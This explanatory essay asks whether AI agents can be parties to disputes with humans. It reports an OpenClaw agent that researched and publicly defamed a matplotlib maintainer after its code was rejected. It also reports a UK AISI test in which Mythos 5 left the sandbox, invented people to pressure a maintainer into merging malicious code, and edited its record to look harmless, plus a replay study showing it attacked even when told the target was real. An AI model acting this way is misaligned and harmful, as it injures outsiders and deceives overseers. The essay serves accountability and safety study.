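# Should AI Agents Be Treated as Parties in Disputes with Humans?

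## What would make an AI agent a party to a dispute?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through accounts and tools with little supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They post in discussions, send code to software projects and publish articles under their own names, and some have come into conflict with people. Some observers have described a few of those conflicts as quarrels between a human and an agent, each with a grievance. Others see them as disputes between people that involve a piece of software.

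Suppose an agent posts repair advice on a cycling forum and a moderator deletes the post as spam. The agent uses the appeals form to file a complaint against the moderator, entering its own username as the complainant. It says that the advice was sound, the deletion was unfair and the post should be restored. The site's staff must then decide whether to treat the complaint as more spam, as a dispute between the agent and the moderator, or as a dispute between the moderator and whoever set the agent running.

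### Who stands behind the agent

There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and required an agent to work with minimal oversight, break a broad objective into smaller goals, change things in the world through its tools, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. They warn that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention, a caution that also applies to "complain".

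The cycling agent produces its complaint through a loop. A language model, usually on another company's servers, receives the agent's instructions, its stored notes and the text of the deletion notice. It returns text containing a next action, such as opening the appeals form. The surrounding software, which engineers call a wrapper, uses a tool, here a web browser, to carry out that action and sends the result back to the model for another round. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the model as recommending actions and the wrapper as responsible for accepting the recommendation and activating the tools. Being "responsible" in this sense means having a job within the system, and it doesn't settle whether anything in the system can deserve blame.

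The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running, instructs it and gives it its accounts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates what an agent can reach, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how freely it decides, which depends on its instructions and on how often a human has to approve a step. An operator usually has a large say in both. (Legal texts often speak of a "deployer", meaning whoever puts the system into service, who may or may not be the operator.)

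The maker of the agent software sets its defaults. The defaults in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, are permissive. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), the agent can open any file that the user who installed it can open, unless that user turns on isolation. OpenClaw typically relies on an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, whose developer trains it and shapes what it will refuse. Strangers write many of the add-on "skills", and by mid-February 2026 a security firm had found more than 800 malicious ones on one public marketplace.

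That leaves the platform on which the agent acts, which decides whether agents may register, whether they must identify themselves, and who reads their complaints. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a platform's choice to allow unmoderated interaction between agents as a safety decision, to be judged under the same duty of care as a developer's choice to leave out content filters. But the argument concerns sites built for agents, and a cycling site that agents have entered uninvited has made less of a choice. It may not know they are there, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 products they studied.

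Lawyers use "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a landlord. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an AI agent also involves a third person, the developer, who defines what the agent can do. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting split between developer and operator in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to assemble their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. So an operator who says "I never told it to complain" may well be telling the truth, but that operator still gave the agent an account and let it write to strangers without approval.

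### Four roles

In ordinary speech, a party is a side. When a dispute is pursued toward a resolution, the word covers four roles: bringing a complaint, answering one, bearing a remedy (paying, apologising, losing a privilege) and receiving a remedy. People seldom need to distinguish these roles because an adult can fill all four, but others can fill only some of them.

| | Brings a complaint | Answers one | Bears a remedy | Receives one |
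|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small child | Through a parent or guardian | Barely | Seldom | Yes, such as damages for an injury |
| Company | Yes, through its officers | Yes, through its officers | Yes, from its own funds | Yes |
| Dog | No | No, the owner does | No, the owner pays | Protection or care at most |
| Press officer | In the employer's name | In the employer's name | No, the employer does | No, the employer does |

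The company is the most useful example for people who want AI agents to be parties, since it shows that a party need not be a human being. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) accept that institutions can be legally and morally responsible, but they reduce an institution's moral agency to that of its members, who could have acted otherwise. A company also has money to lose. Anyone who wants to model an agent on a company has to explain what would take the place of the members and the money.

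*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) analyses interviews with 27 AI professionals. One of them, a computer science professor, offered a different comparison, observing that when a dog bites you, you sue the owner. The owner faces the claim even though the dog acted on its own and perhaps nobody ordered or expected the bite. A court may order the dog's destruction, which protects the neighbours but doesn't pay the victim's hospital bill, and hardly anyone would say that the dog had answered for the bite.

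The cycling agent looks most like the press officer. It can write complaints and replies to them at any length. If the appeal succeeds and the post reappears, the operator benefits, unless the agent has interests of its own. If the site closes the account instead, the operator loses it.

A press officer, however, has an employer and can lose the job for straying from the brief. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of case studies of agents working among people and other agents, reports that people often implicitly treat the owner as the responsible party, while the agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. The complaint on the cycling site may therefore not have been made on anyone's behalf, and the operator may not know it exists.

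### Conversation, procedure, court

How much an empty role matters depends on the setting. In conversation, a party is whoever takes one side of the exchange, so an AI can be one even if nobody owes it anything. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) write about people and AI systems that make judgments together. They expect more "reasonable disagreements", in which both can give grounds for a conclusion. In what they call a preliminary theory, the kind of conflict depends on how the person sees the AI. Someone who sees it as an advanced tool treats a disagreement as technical and goes back to the data, while someone who sees it as a teammate may experience the disagreement as a lack of support or a breach of role, which may take dialogue to settle.

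Being a party under a community's own procedures involves more, because those procedures set out who may appeal, who must reply and what penalties follow. A hobby site, a software project or Wikipedia has wide freedom in writing these rules. The cycling site could accept appeals from agents simply because some deletions are mistakes and the people who run the site want to hear about them. That would make the agent a complainant but give it no other role.

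Courts have the least freedom to decide who counts as a party. To sue or be sued, an entity needs legal personhood, which is the ability to hold rights and duties, and Porter and colleagues state that no legal system gives AI systems that status. The cycling agent could thus be a party to the thread and a permitted complainant in the appeal, but it could not be a party to a lawsuit over the same events, where it would be part of the evidence.

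### Explaining oneself to someone who can judge

Scholars of government have described answering more exactly than the other three roles. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever judges the actor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition applies elsewhere too.

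The forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or it can be a professional body, a parliament or a court, so the definition covers a site's appeals panel as well as a judge. The consequences can be informal. For a public official, having to give an account in front of television cameras may count as one. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor has only supplied information.

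That condition is hard for agents to meet. If asked why it filed the complaint, the cycling agent will give reasons at once, probably good ones. But if nothing the site does next can count as a consequence for the agent, then by Bovens's definition the site has not held anyone to account.

Bovens also discusses the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, make the person at the top answer for everyone below, pick out any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. A minister who resigns over a clerk's error, for example, answers for something the minister did not do. In all four cases, the one held to account is a human being or a body with its own legal standing.

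Dubnick and O'Kelly (2019), in *Dissecting the Semantics of Accountability and Its Misuse*, object that the forum metaphor is too narrow and call for a much broader view of accountability as a relation. That may be right for the study of government, but the narrowness is an advantage when deciding who belongs in a dispute because it provides a test that a candidate can fail.

### Cause, responsibility and liability

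Suppose the agent's complaint also falsely accuses the moderator of taking money from a bicycle brand, and the site suspends the moderator for a month. We would naturally say that the agent did this. Porter and colleagues, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish several things that such a sentence can mean.

Calling an AI agent a party to a dispute can mean that it was a cause of the outcome, which is an easy condition to meet. Under one proposed test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The agent's complaint meets this test, as do the operator's decision to give it an account and the site's habit of suspending first and investigating later.

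An actor is morally responsible for an outcome only if it was a cause of it, could have refrained, and could have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people expect of one another. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems fail the second condition because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Their argument depends heavily on that premise, which is open to argument. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion from different premises, such as that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding.

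Liability means exposure to a legal sanction. In negligence, a common basis for civil claims in common-law countries, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the duty's scope. A claim against an AI system fails at the first step, because the system can have tasks but no legal duties. Liability can also reach people who did nothing wrong. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this vicarious responsibility does not require the person who bears it to have helped cause the harm. A dog's owner may be in much the same position when the dog injures someone. Holding an AI agent's operator liable therefore does not imply that the operator is morally at fault, and the operator may still be liable when the agent is identified as the cause.

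### Two sides, or one side and its software

The symmetric framing treats a conflict as one between a human and an agent, with the same kind of grievances on both sides. This framing has some merit. The agent's name is on the complaint, and if the operator's only instruction was to "be helpful to cyclists", it would be false to report that the operator accused the moderator of corruption. Taking the agent seriously as a disputant also has practical value. Matthews and colleagues observe that people who disagree with an automated system often ignore it and rely on their own judgment, which hurts them whenever the system was right. Similarly, a moderator who dismisses every complaint from an agent will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

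Against this, Nguyen and colleagues warn of accountability "directed at actors that cannot bear it in any meaningful sense". They argue that being accountable is an institutional status, like being a company director. Someone who knows a great deal about business still has to be appointed, and institutions give such positions to those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences. If the only candidate can do none of this, there is no one to hold accountable. Meanwhile, the people who could answer for what happened may stay out of sight, as one agent's operator did for over a week after the agent attacked a maintainer of the software library matplotlib for rejecting its code.

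In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) makes a related criticism of AI companies' safety policies. Singhal argues that a model reflects the judgment of the many people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted its principles. It becomes their "spokesman", and when it fails it is "the only party in view". Singhal holds that only people and institutions can be held to account, each according to what they knew, what authority they had and whether they could have stepped in. Singhal bases this argument on how policies and statutes define failure, does not examine whether anyone has escaped consequences because of such wording, and concedes that the machine absorbs blame "in explanation if not in law".

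These positions conflict less than they seem to. The site's staff can argue with the agent about chain lubricant, let its appeal proceed, and still hold the operator responsible for the false accusation. The conflict begins when someone concludes that because the agent took part in the conversation, it should also answer for its conduct and bear the penalty. The objection to that inference has a weakness too, because it assumes that some human behind the agent can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers who write about a "responsibility gap" doubt this for systems that act in ways nobody controlled or foresaw.

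## What happened when AI agents attacked or pressured software maintainers?

The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in February 2026 went by the name MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. It has about 130 million downloads a month, and volunteers look after it. A maintainer decides which changes go into a project's official code. Anyone else who wants a change edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the official version. Each pull request has a page on GitHub, the site where matplotlib keeps its code, and people discuss the change there until a maintainer merges or closes the request.

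### A task for beginners

Matplotlib's maintainers label some easy tasks "Good first issue". Willison (2026) recounts that a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 in response to one of these, which described a possible small speed-up. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of his four blog posts about the affair, Shambaugh calls the closure routine. Coding agents had brought a surge of poor submissions to open-source projects, and matplotlib had started requiring new code to involve a human who could show that they understood the change.

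In a follow-up, Shambaugh gave a second reason, which concerned the task's label. He said he had found the speed-up himself and had spent longer writing up the task and measuring the gain than it would have taken to write the code. The maintainers leave tasks with that label open so that new programmers can learn on something small, with help, and he thought the effort of preparing one was "wasted on ephemeral AI agents".

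The maintainers later decided that they wouldn't have accepted the speed-up from anyone, because it was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code. A reader named John complained under the post that a human newcomer would also have been angry about the wasted time, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code for its performance. John has a point about the task, which was a poor one to offer anybody. But Shambaugh closed the request because an AI agent had sent it, and to that extent the agent's complaint was accurate.

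### The agent's accusation

The agent answered the closure with a link to a post on its own website, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It wrote that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", and claimed that he felt threatened, wondered what his own value would be if an AI could do the work, and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". The agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the web for personal information about him. Shambaugh said it also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, "Two Hours of War", the agent listed lessons for others, including that research can be a weapon and that they should not "accept discrimination quietly".

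The agent framed the dispute as symmetric before any onlooker did. Its post describes a contributor with a grievance and a gatekeeper who caused it, and in the passages Shambaugh reproduces, the agent never mentions that somebody set it running.

Shambaugh found a fledgling agent's anger "funny, almost endearing", but he thought the appropriate response was terror. He believed an AI had tried to bully its way into widely used software by attacking a maintainer's reputation. He wondered how an employer's AI tool would interpret the post when it looked him up, and what a similar agent could extract from someone hiding an affair.

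### "I will extend you grace"

Shambaugh also replied directly to the agent on the pull request page. He wrote that people and AI agents were still developing norms for dealing with each other, so "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." He explained the reasons for the closure and told the agent that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was a "wholly inappropriate response" and that it should first have left a comment asking for an explanation. He said such personal attacks would normally earn an immediate ban, but he would hold off to see how things developed.

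A maintainer might write all of this to a hot-headed student. But in the same reply, Shambaugh said he couldn't tell how much a human was involved, and that in any case "responsibility for an agent's conduct in this community rests on whoever deployed it."

The two attitudes are compatible, as they were for the staff of the cycling site. An agent can take in a rule and produce something different next time, which is reason enough to tell it the rule. Shambaugh says in his first post that he wrote the reply mostly to teach future agents that would crawl the page how to make useful contributions. Read that way, much of the reply is closer to posted instructions than to an answer to an opponent. The line about grace fits this reading less well, because it makes little sense to hope for grace from something that cannot give it, but the line may simply have been polite.

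In his reply, Shambaugh invited the agent to ask for clarification of a decision it disagreed with. But he asked AI agents not to comment on matplotlib's AI policy, because that discussion belonged to the maintainers, the wider open-source community and society. He also held a ban in reserve, but it would have applied to an account that the operator could replace.

Holding someone responsible depended on finding the agent's operator, which Shambaugh conceded he could not do. He wrote that whoever deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but that in practice nobody could find out whose computer it was running on. Anyone can set up OpenClaw anonymously at home, and Moltbook, a social network for agents that had just launched, required only an unverified X account. This is an identification problem, in which a responsible human exists but nobody can find them. Shambaugh asked the operator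 to get in touch, anonymously if they liked, and suggested that anyone unsure whether the agent was theirs should check.

### The apology

The agent apologised on the pull request page and in another post, and kept sending code to other projects. The agent's account already held copies of 26 projects, many of them in computational chemistry and scientific Python, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

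Ryan Chibana objected, in a post about the case, that an agent's apology involves no human accountability. This was true when the agent apologised, because its operator had not come forward to defend or disown the attack. The apology still had some value for Shambaugh, because anyone who came across the quarrel could now see that the agent had backed down. But a person who apologises usually also gives others some reason to expect better conduct. Here, that reason could come only from the agent's stored notes, its instructions and the model it ran on, all of which the operator controlled.

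### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they described the project as a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. They had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the rest of their system, and had given the agent its own accounts. This setup protected the operator's personal data, according to Shambaugh's fourth post (copied on the Longterm Wiki), but it did not protect the people the agent dealt with.

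The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company had the full picture of what the agent was doing. The model that wrote the apology may therefore not have been the one that wrote the attack. If so, we can infer very little from the shared name on the two posts about whether the agent had changed its mind, or why.

According to the operator, the agent ran largely on its own, working through scheduled tasks and receiving only brief messages from the operator. The Decoder reports that the operator neither commissioned the post about Shambaugh nor read it before publication, and later apologised to him. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

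OpenClaw agents read a plain-text personality file, SOUL.md, that describes who they are and how they should behave. The default version, parts of which Shambaugh quotes in his second post, includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also encourages the agent to have opinions, to be resourceful before asking for help, and to update the file as it learns who it is, so both the operator and the agent can edit it. Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh described how such a file might have led to the attack. He imagined that someone had combined the defaults with a description of the agent as a scientific coding specialist, there to improve open-source code and write about the experience. Such an agent could treat a rejection as an attack on its purpose, and writing an indignant post would fit the instruction to be resourceful.

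The operator's version went further than the defaults, including the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator said they could not tell which model had added or changed some of these lines, and assumed the file had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook early on. Some readers thought the operator had made this up afterward as an excuse. Even if it is true, it is a weak excuse, because the operator let the agent's instructions change without tracking them while the agent was writing to strangers under accounts the operator had supplied.

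Nearly all of this comes from the operator's own account. Outsiders could see the agent's posts and code requests, and that it kept going, but not its scheduled tasks, its private messages, the history of its personality file or which model it used on the night in question. The operator was anonymous, and so risked little by leaving something out. The operator also had an obvious interest in saying that nobody had asked for the attack, which was the most important claim in the account.

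The operator of Ember, another OpenClaw agent, posted a comment in Ember's name under Shambaugh's second post. The comment describes a personality file in which Ember and the operator had made deliberate choices, including a requirement to ask before acting externally. Nobody can verify that either, and one reader dismissed the comment as AI slop. Still, MJ Rathbun's operator could have taken the same precaution.

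### How autonomous was it?

Shambaugh thought from the start that probably no human had told the agent to write the attack. In his third post, he supported this with a record of the agent's GitHub activity, built with the help of a reader, Robert Lehmann. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in.

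One person can't type for 59 hours, so the record is good evidence that software was running unattended for most of that time. It is much weaker evidence that the software wrote the post without direction, because an operator can send a single message during an automated run without visibly changing the pattern of activity. The operator says they did send messages, but only short ones.

Others were less willing to assume that the agent had acted autonomously. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and recalls that Moltbook had contained a great deal of human activity presented as interesting AI behaviour. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that an AI can no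 more assume responsibility than a typewriter can. The typewriter comparison understates what the software can do, such as looking up someone's employment history, but Feenberg's demand for the prompt is harder to dismiss.

Researchers at Anthropic (2026), by contrast, describe the agent as autonomous and call the case a "real-world warning sign". They mention it only briefly, to introduce an account of their own simulation experiments from summer 2026, and offer no new evidence about who prompted which actions.

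Shambaugh thought it didn't matter very much whether a human had ordered the post. Even if one had, he argued, the agent had still complied, whereas ChatGPT or Claude would have refused such a request made through their websites. He warned that one person with a hundred such agents could defame thousands of people. A reader with the username "ag" disagreed sharply, arguing that a human had very probably wanted to punish Shambaugh and that people who work with AI benefit from blurring the line between what users intend and what a system generates. The reader gave little weight to the other systems' refusals, since nobody would have explicitly asked for a hit piece. They would have asked for an emotional response against discrimination.

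Shambaugh was thinking of the next target, for whom an attack is equally unpleasant whether it comes from malice or neglect, while "Ag" was thinking about blame, which depends heavily on that difference. Someone who orders a smear has done something worse than someone who leaves a badly instructed program running, and both have done something different from a careful operator whose agent surprises them. The evidence doesn't show which of the first two happened, but the operator's own description largely rules out the third. Shambaugh's rule in the thread, that whoever deployed the agent is responsible, applied in all three cases, which was probably sensible given how little anyone knew.

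### Which page people read first

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent. The estimate is informal, since he did not describe a count or a sample. He was also the target of the attack, and people who comment are not typical of people who read. He noticed that readers generally took the agent's side when someone had linked them directly to its blog, but not when they had come through his own post or the full discussion on GitHub.

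Shambaugh put this down to the quality of the writing. The post was emotionally compelling, and checking every claim in it would have taken far more work than most readers would give a link. That probably explains most of it, but some readers who knew his side also sympathised with the agent. John, who had read Shambaugh's explanation closely enough to argue with it, considered such agents victims. Another reader told Shambaugh that he was fighting with an interface and that there was "NO ONE THERE". A third replied that this was the point, because the damage could still be real, and asked who was responsible when a model went rogue. In those first days, readers who wanted to be angry with somebody could name only Shambaugh or the agent, because the operator had not given a name.

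Within days, the technology site Ars Technica published a second false text about Shambaugh, an article on the affair that attributed quotations to his blog that he had never written. Shambaugh's site blocks AI systems from collecting its text. He guessed that the journalists had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotes, or for the whole article, and that it had made up plausible ones when it could not open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

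Here too an AI system had generated untrue material about a named person, and this time it appeared in a much larger publication. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica for a correction and an explanation rather than arguing with the chatbot, and Ars Technica had to respond because its name was on the article. The two texts differed in content, and no one suggests that the invented quotations were meant to hurt him. But the practical difference was that an identifiable outlet had published the quotations, while the other text came from an account with nobody visible behind it.

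### A test that reached a real maintainer

In July 2026 another AI agent pressured a software maintainer. This time the operator was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. AISI had given agents a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding protected data inside a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

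In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the request, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

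MJ Rathbun argued under its own name, whereas Mythos 5 posed as invented people, so the maintainer may not have known they were dealing with an AI. The operators' conduct differed more. AISI shut down the runs within an hour of the first alert and published its account on August 4. It told GitHub what had happened, worked with the site to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected.

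AISI also listed its own part in what happened. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' safety filters off, and its monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. AISI says the prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

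AISI therefore gave an account of its conduct that others could criticise, and they did. In *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and several similar incidents was a lack of monitoring, and that "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was to carry out a review.

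Anthropic, the developer, also responded, though more cautiously. In a statement in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it said that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. Its fuller response in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), examined the nine runs, out of Mythos 5's 43, that had affected outsiders.

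The agent's conduct was still alarming, but a maintainer who wanted an explanation had an address to write to, and nobody needed to get an apology from Mythos 5.

### Telling the model that the target was real

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". A charitable explanation is that the model mistakenly believed they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's assessment, introduces an attempt to check this explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report the full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

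During a long task, the software around a model periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 steps in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the task's scope.

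After about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 in place, it still proceeded with the attack in every sample the investigators observed.

So the mistake of fact explains less than it seemed to. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that many of the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were bad. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse and that they lack information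 about how Anthropic trained the model.

Other models behaved similarly, to a lesser extent. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic's improvement may be smaller than it looks, because its newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing whether they act as intended, and they may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

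The replay is only indirect evidence about the apology in the matplotlib case, because nobody outside knows which models MJ Rathbun was running on. Mythos 5 could say that an attack was wrong and still carry it out in the middle of a task. An agent that apologizes gracefully when criticized may likewise attack again after its next rejection. The way to find out is to look at its next few pull requests.

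When the investigators kept the 16 statements and added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That is still too many, but an order worked far better than information about the victim. An agent's operator is best placed to give such an order, and AISI acknowledges that in the original test it had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to refrain from manipulating people. The institute says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions.

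## Why do people blame the agent itself?

Shambaugh held MJ Rathbun's deployer responsible, but he also told the agent that its post was a wholly inappropriate response. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Both reactions treat software as able to act rightly or wrongly. Psychologists have run many experiments on when people do this. It is harder to establish whether people who blame the agent then blame the humans less, as critics of the symmetric framing fear.

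### Seeing a mind in software

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for how far people credit something with a mind. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner of Harvard published a survey in which volunteers compared characters including a frog, a baby, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot. The volunteers' answers varied along two dimensions. Agency covers capacities such as planning and self-control, and experience covers feelings such as pain and hunger. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), the results overturned the traditional idea that people rank minds on a single scale from less to more.

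Bower reports in *Two dimensions of mind perception* that volunteers thought characters high in agency, such as adults, deserved punishment for a misdeed, but most wanted to avoid harming characters high in experience, such as a young girl. God scored high on agency and low on experience. People can therefore think something deserves blame without believing it can suffer, and they don't have to see an AI agent as a fellow creature to condemn it.

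An agent that looks up an opponent's history and publishes an argument about it shows much of what people count as agency. It also writes well, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues matters a great deal, because language normally comes from people and readers therefore take fluent text as a sign of beliefs and feelings. The paper calls this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and suggests that knowing the writer is a computer may not be enough to stop it. The paper is a review that proposes this effect but does not measure it, though older experiments suggest that people see intentions in things with little prompting. People who watched a short animation of moving triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

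### From a broken norm to blame

Mind perception helps explain why people would blame an AI agent at all. The path model in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) is the most detailed account of how people decide whom to blame and how much.

On this model, an observer first notices that an event has violated a norm, then looks for a person or group that caused it. If there isn't one, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. Otherwise, the observer asks whether the person or group acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the reasons for it, and blame is minimal if they were good and maximal if they were bad. If the act was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person or group should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether they could have (capacity).

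MJ Rathbun's post about Shambaugh breaks a norm against attacking volunteers, and the agent's name is on it. The post looks intentional because it is full of reasons, and the reasons are poor, so a reader blames the agent heavily. The operator says they neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, so for them the questions are whether they should have prevented it and whether they could have. Someone who gives software an account and lets it write to strangers arguably should keep an eye on it, and this operator could have required approval before anything went out. So the operator is to blame too. The model does not require the agent and the operator to split a fixed amount of blame.

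But the second judgment takes more information than the first. Malle and colleagues stress that people who blame someone publicly must be able to give grounds. It is acceptable to call an act wrong without being able to say why, but odd to say that a man deserves blame and that you can't explain it. Readers had grounds of a sort for blaming the agent, since anyone could read its supposed reasons. They had very few for blaming the operator, because for a week nobody knew who the operator was or what they had told the agent to do.

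Blaming an agent also carries little of the risk of blaming a person, because a false accusation against a person can hurt someone innocent, and the accuser may suffer for it.

Malle and colleagues developed their model for judgments of people. It doesn't obviously apply to machines, but later experiments give reasonable support for extending it to them.

### The bank-hacking experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in Britain and the United States variations on one story. A widely used AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses, after a conversation with a user named Henry Brown. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how far the AI and Brown had each caused the outcome, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely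 the hack would have been without the AI and without Brown.

In the first study, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI works out for itself that robbing a bank is the best way. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. When they explained their ratings, they mentioned intent or foresight most often (26% of responses), then autonomy (20%) and the breaking of norms (18%). These are close to the factors in the path model.

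The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided. In the low-agency version, Brown tells the AI to infiltrate the bank's accounts, so he sets both the goal and the means. The medium-agency version repeats the first study, in which Brown sets the goal and the AI chooses the means. In the high-agency version, Brown only tells the AI that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI develops its own plan to gain influence in society, which requires money.

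Participants gave the AI a blame score of 47 and Brown 87 when Brown chose the means, but about 74 and 50 when the AI chose them. Letting the AI choose the goal as well barely changed the scores, which were 73 and 49. Participants seem to have based blame on who decided to commit the crime, so once the AI had made that decision, a more sinister motive didn't increase its blame.

Brown's average blame rating of 49 in the last version is strange, because he hadn't asked for anything illegal, or even for money. But the ratings had a standard deviation of 35 points, so many participants must have blamed him very little and many others a great deal.

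### The same act by a human

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles to find out whether the AI's blame score depended on what it did or on its being an AI. This time the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Together, the two studies give a blame score for a human and an AI in each of four positions.

| What the person or AI did | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking explicitly | 87 | 57 |
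| Carried out that order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money, quickly | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to get it | 94 | 74 |

The human got more blame than the AI in every row. The gap is widest for following an explicit order, presumably because a person can refuse to rob a bank and participants doubted that the AI could. Carro and Lagnado also think perceived autonomy explains the pattern, but they did not measure it directly. Some of the swapped stories involve an AI raising funds for its own political campaign, and participants may have had trouble taking that AI seriously as an instigator.

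So participants readily blamed the AI, but less than they blamed humans. Not all research finds this. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) summarises earlier studies as finding that people generally blame AI agents more than humans for similar behaviour. Carro and Lagnado call the evidence mixed, with results that differ between cars, clinics and farms.

### Adding the developer

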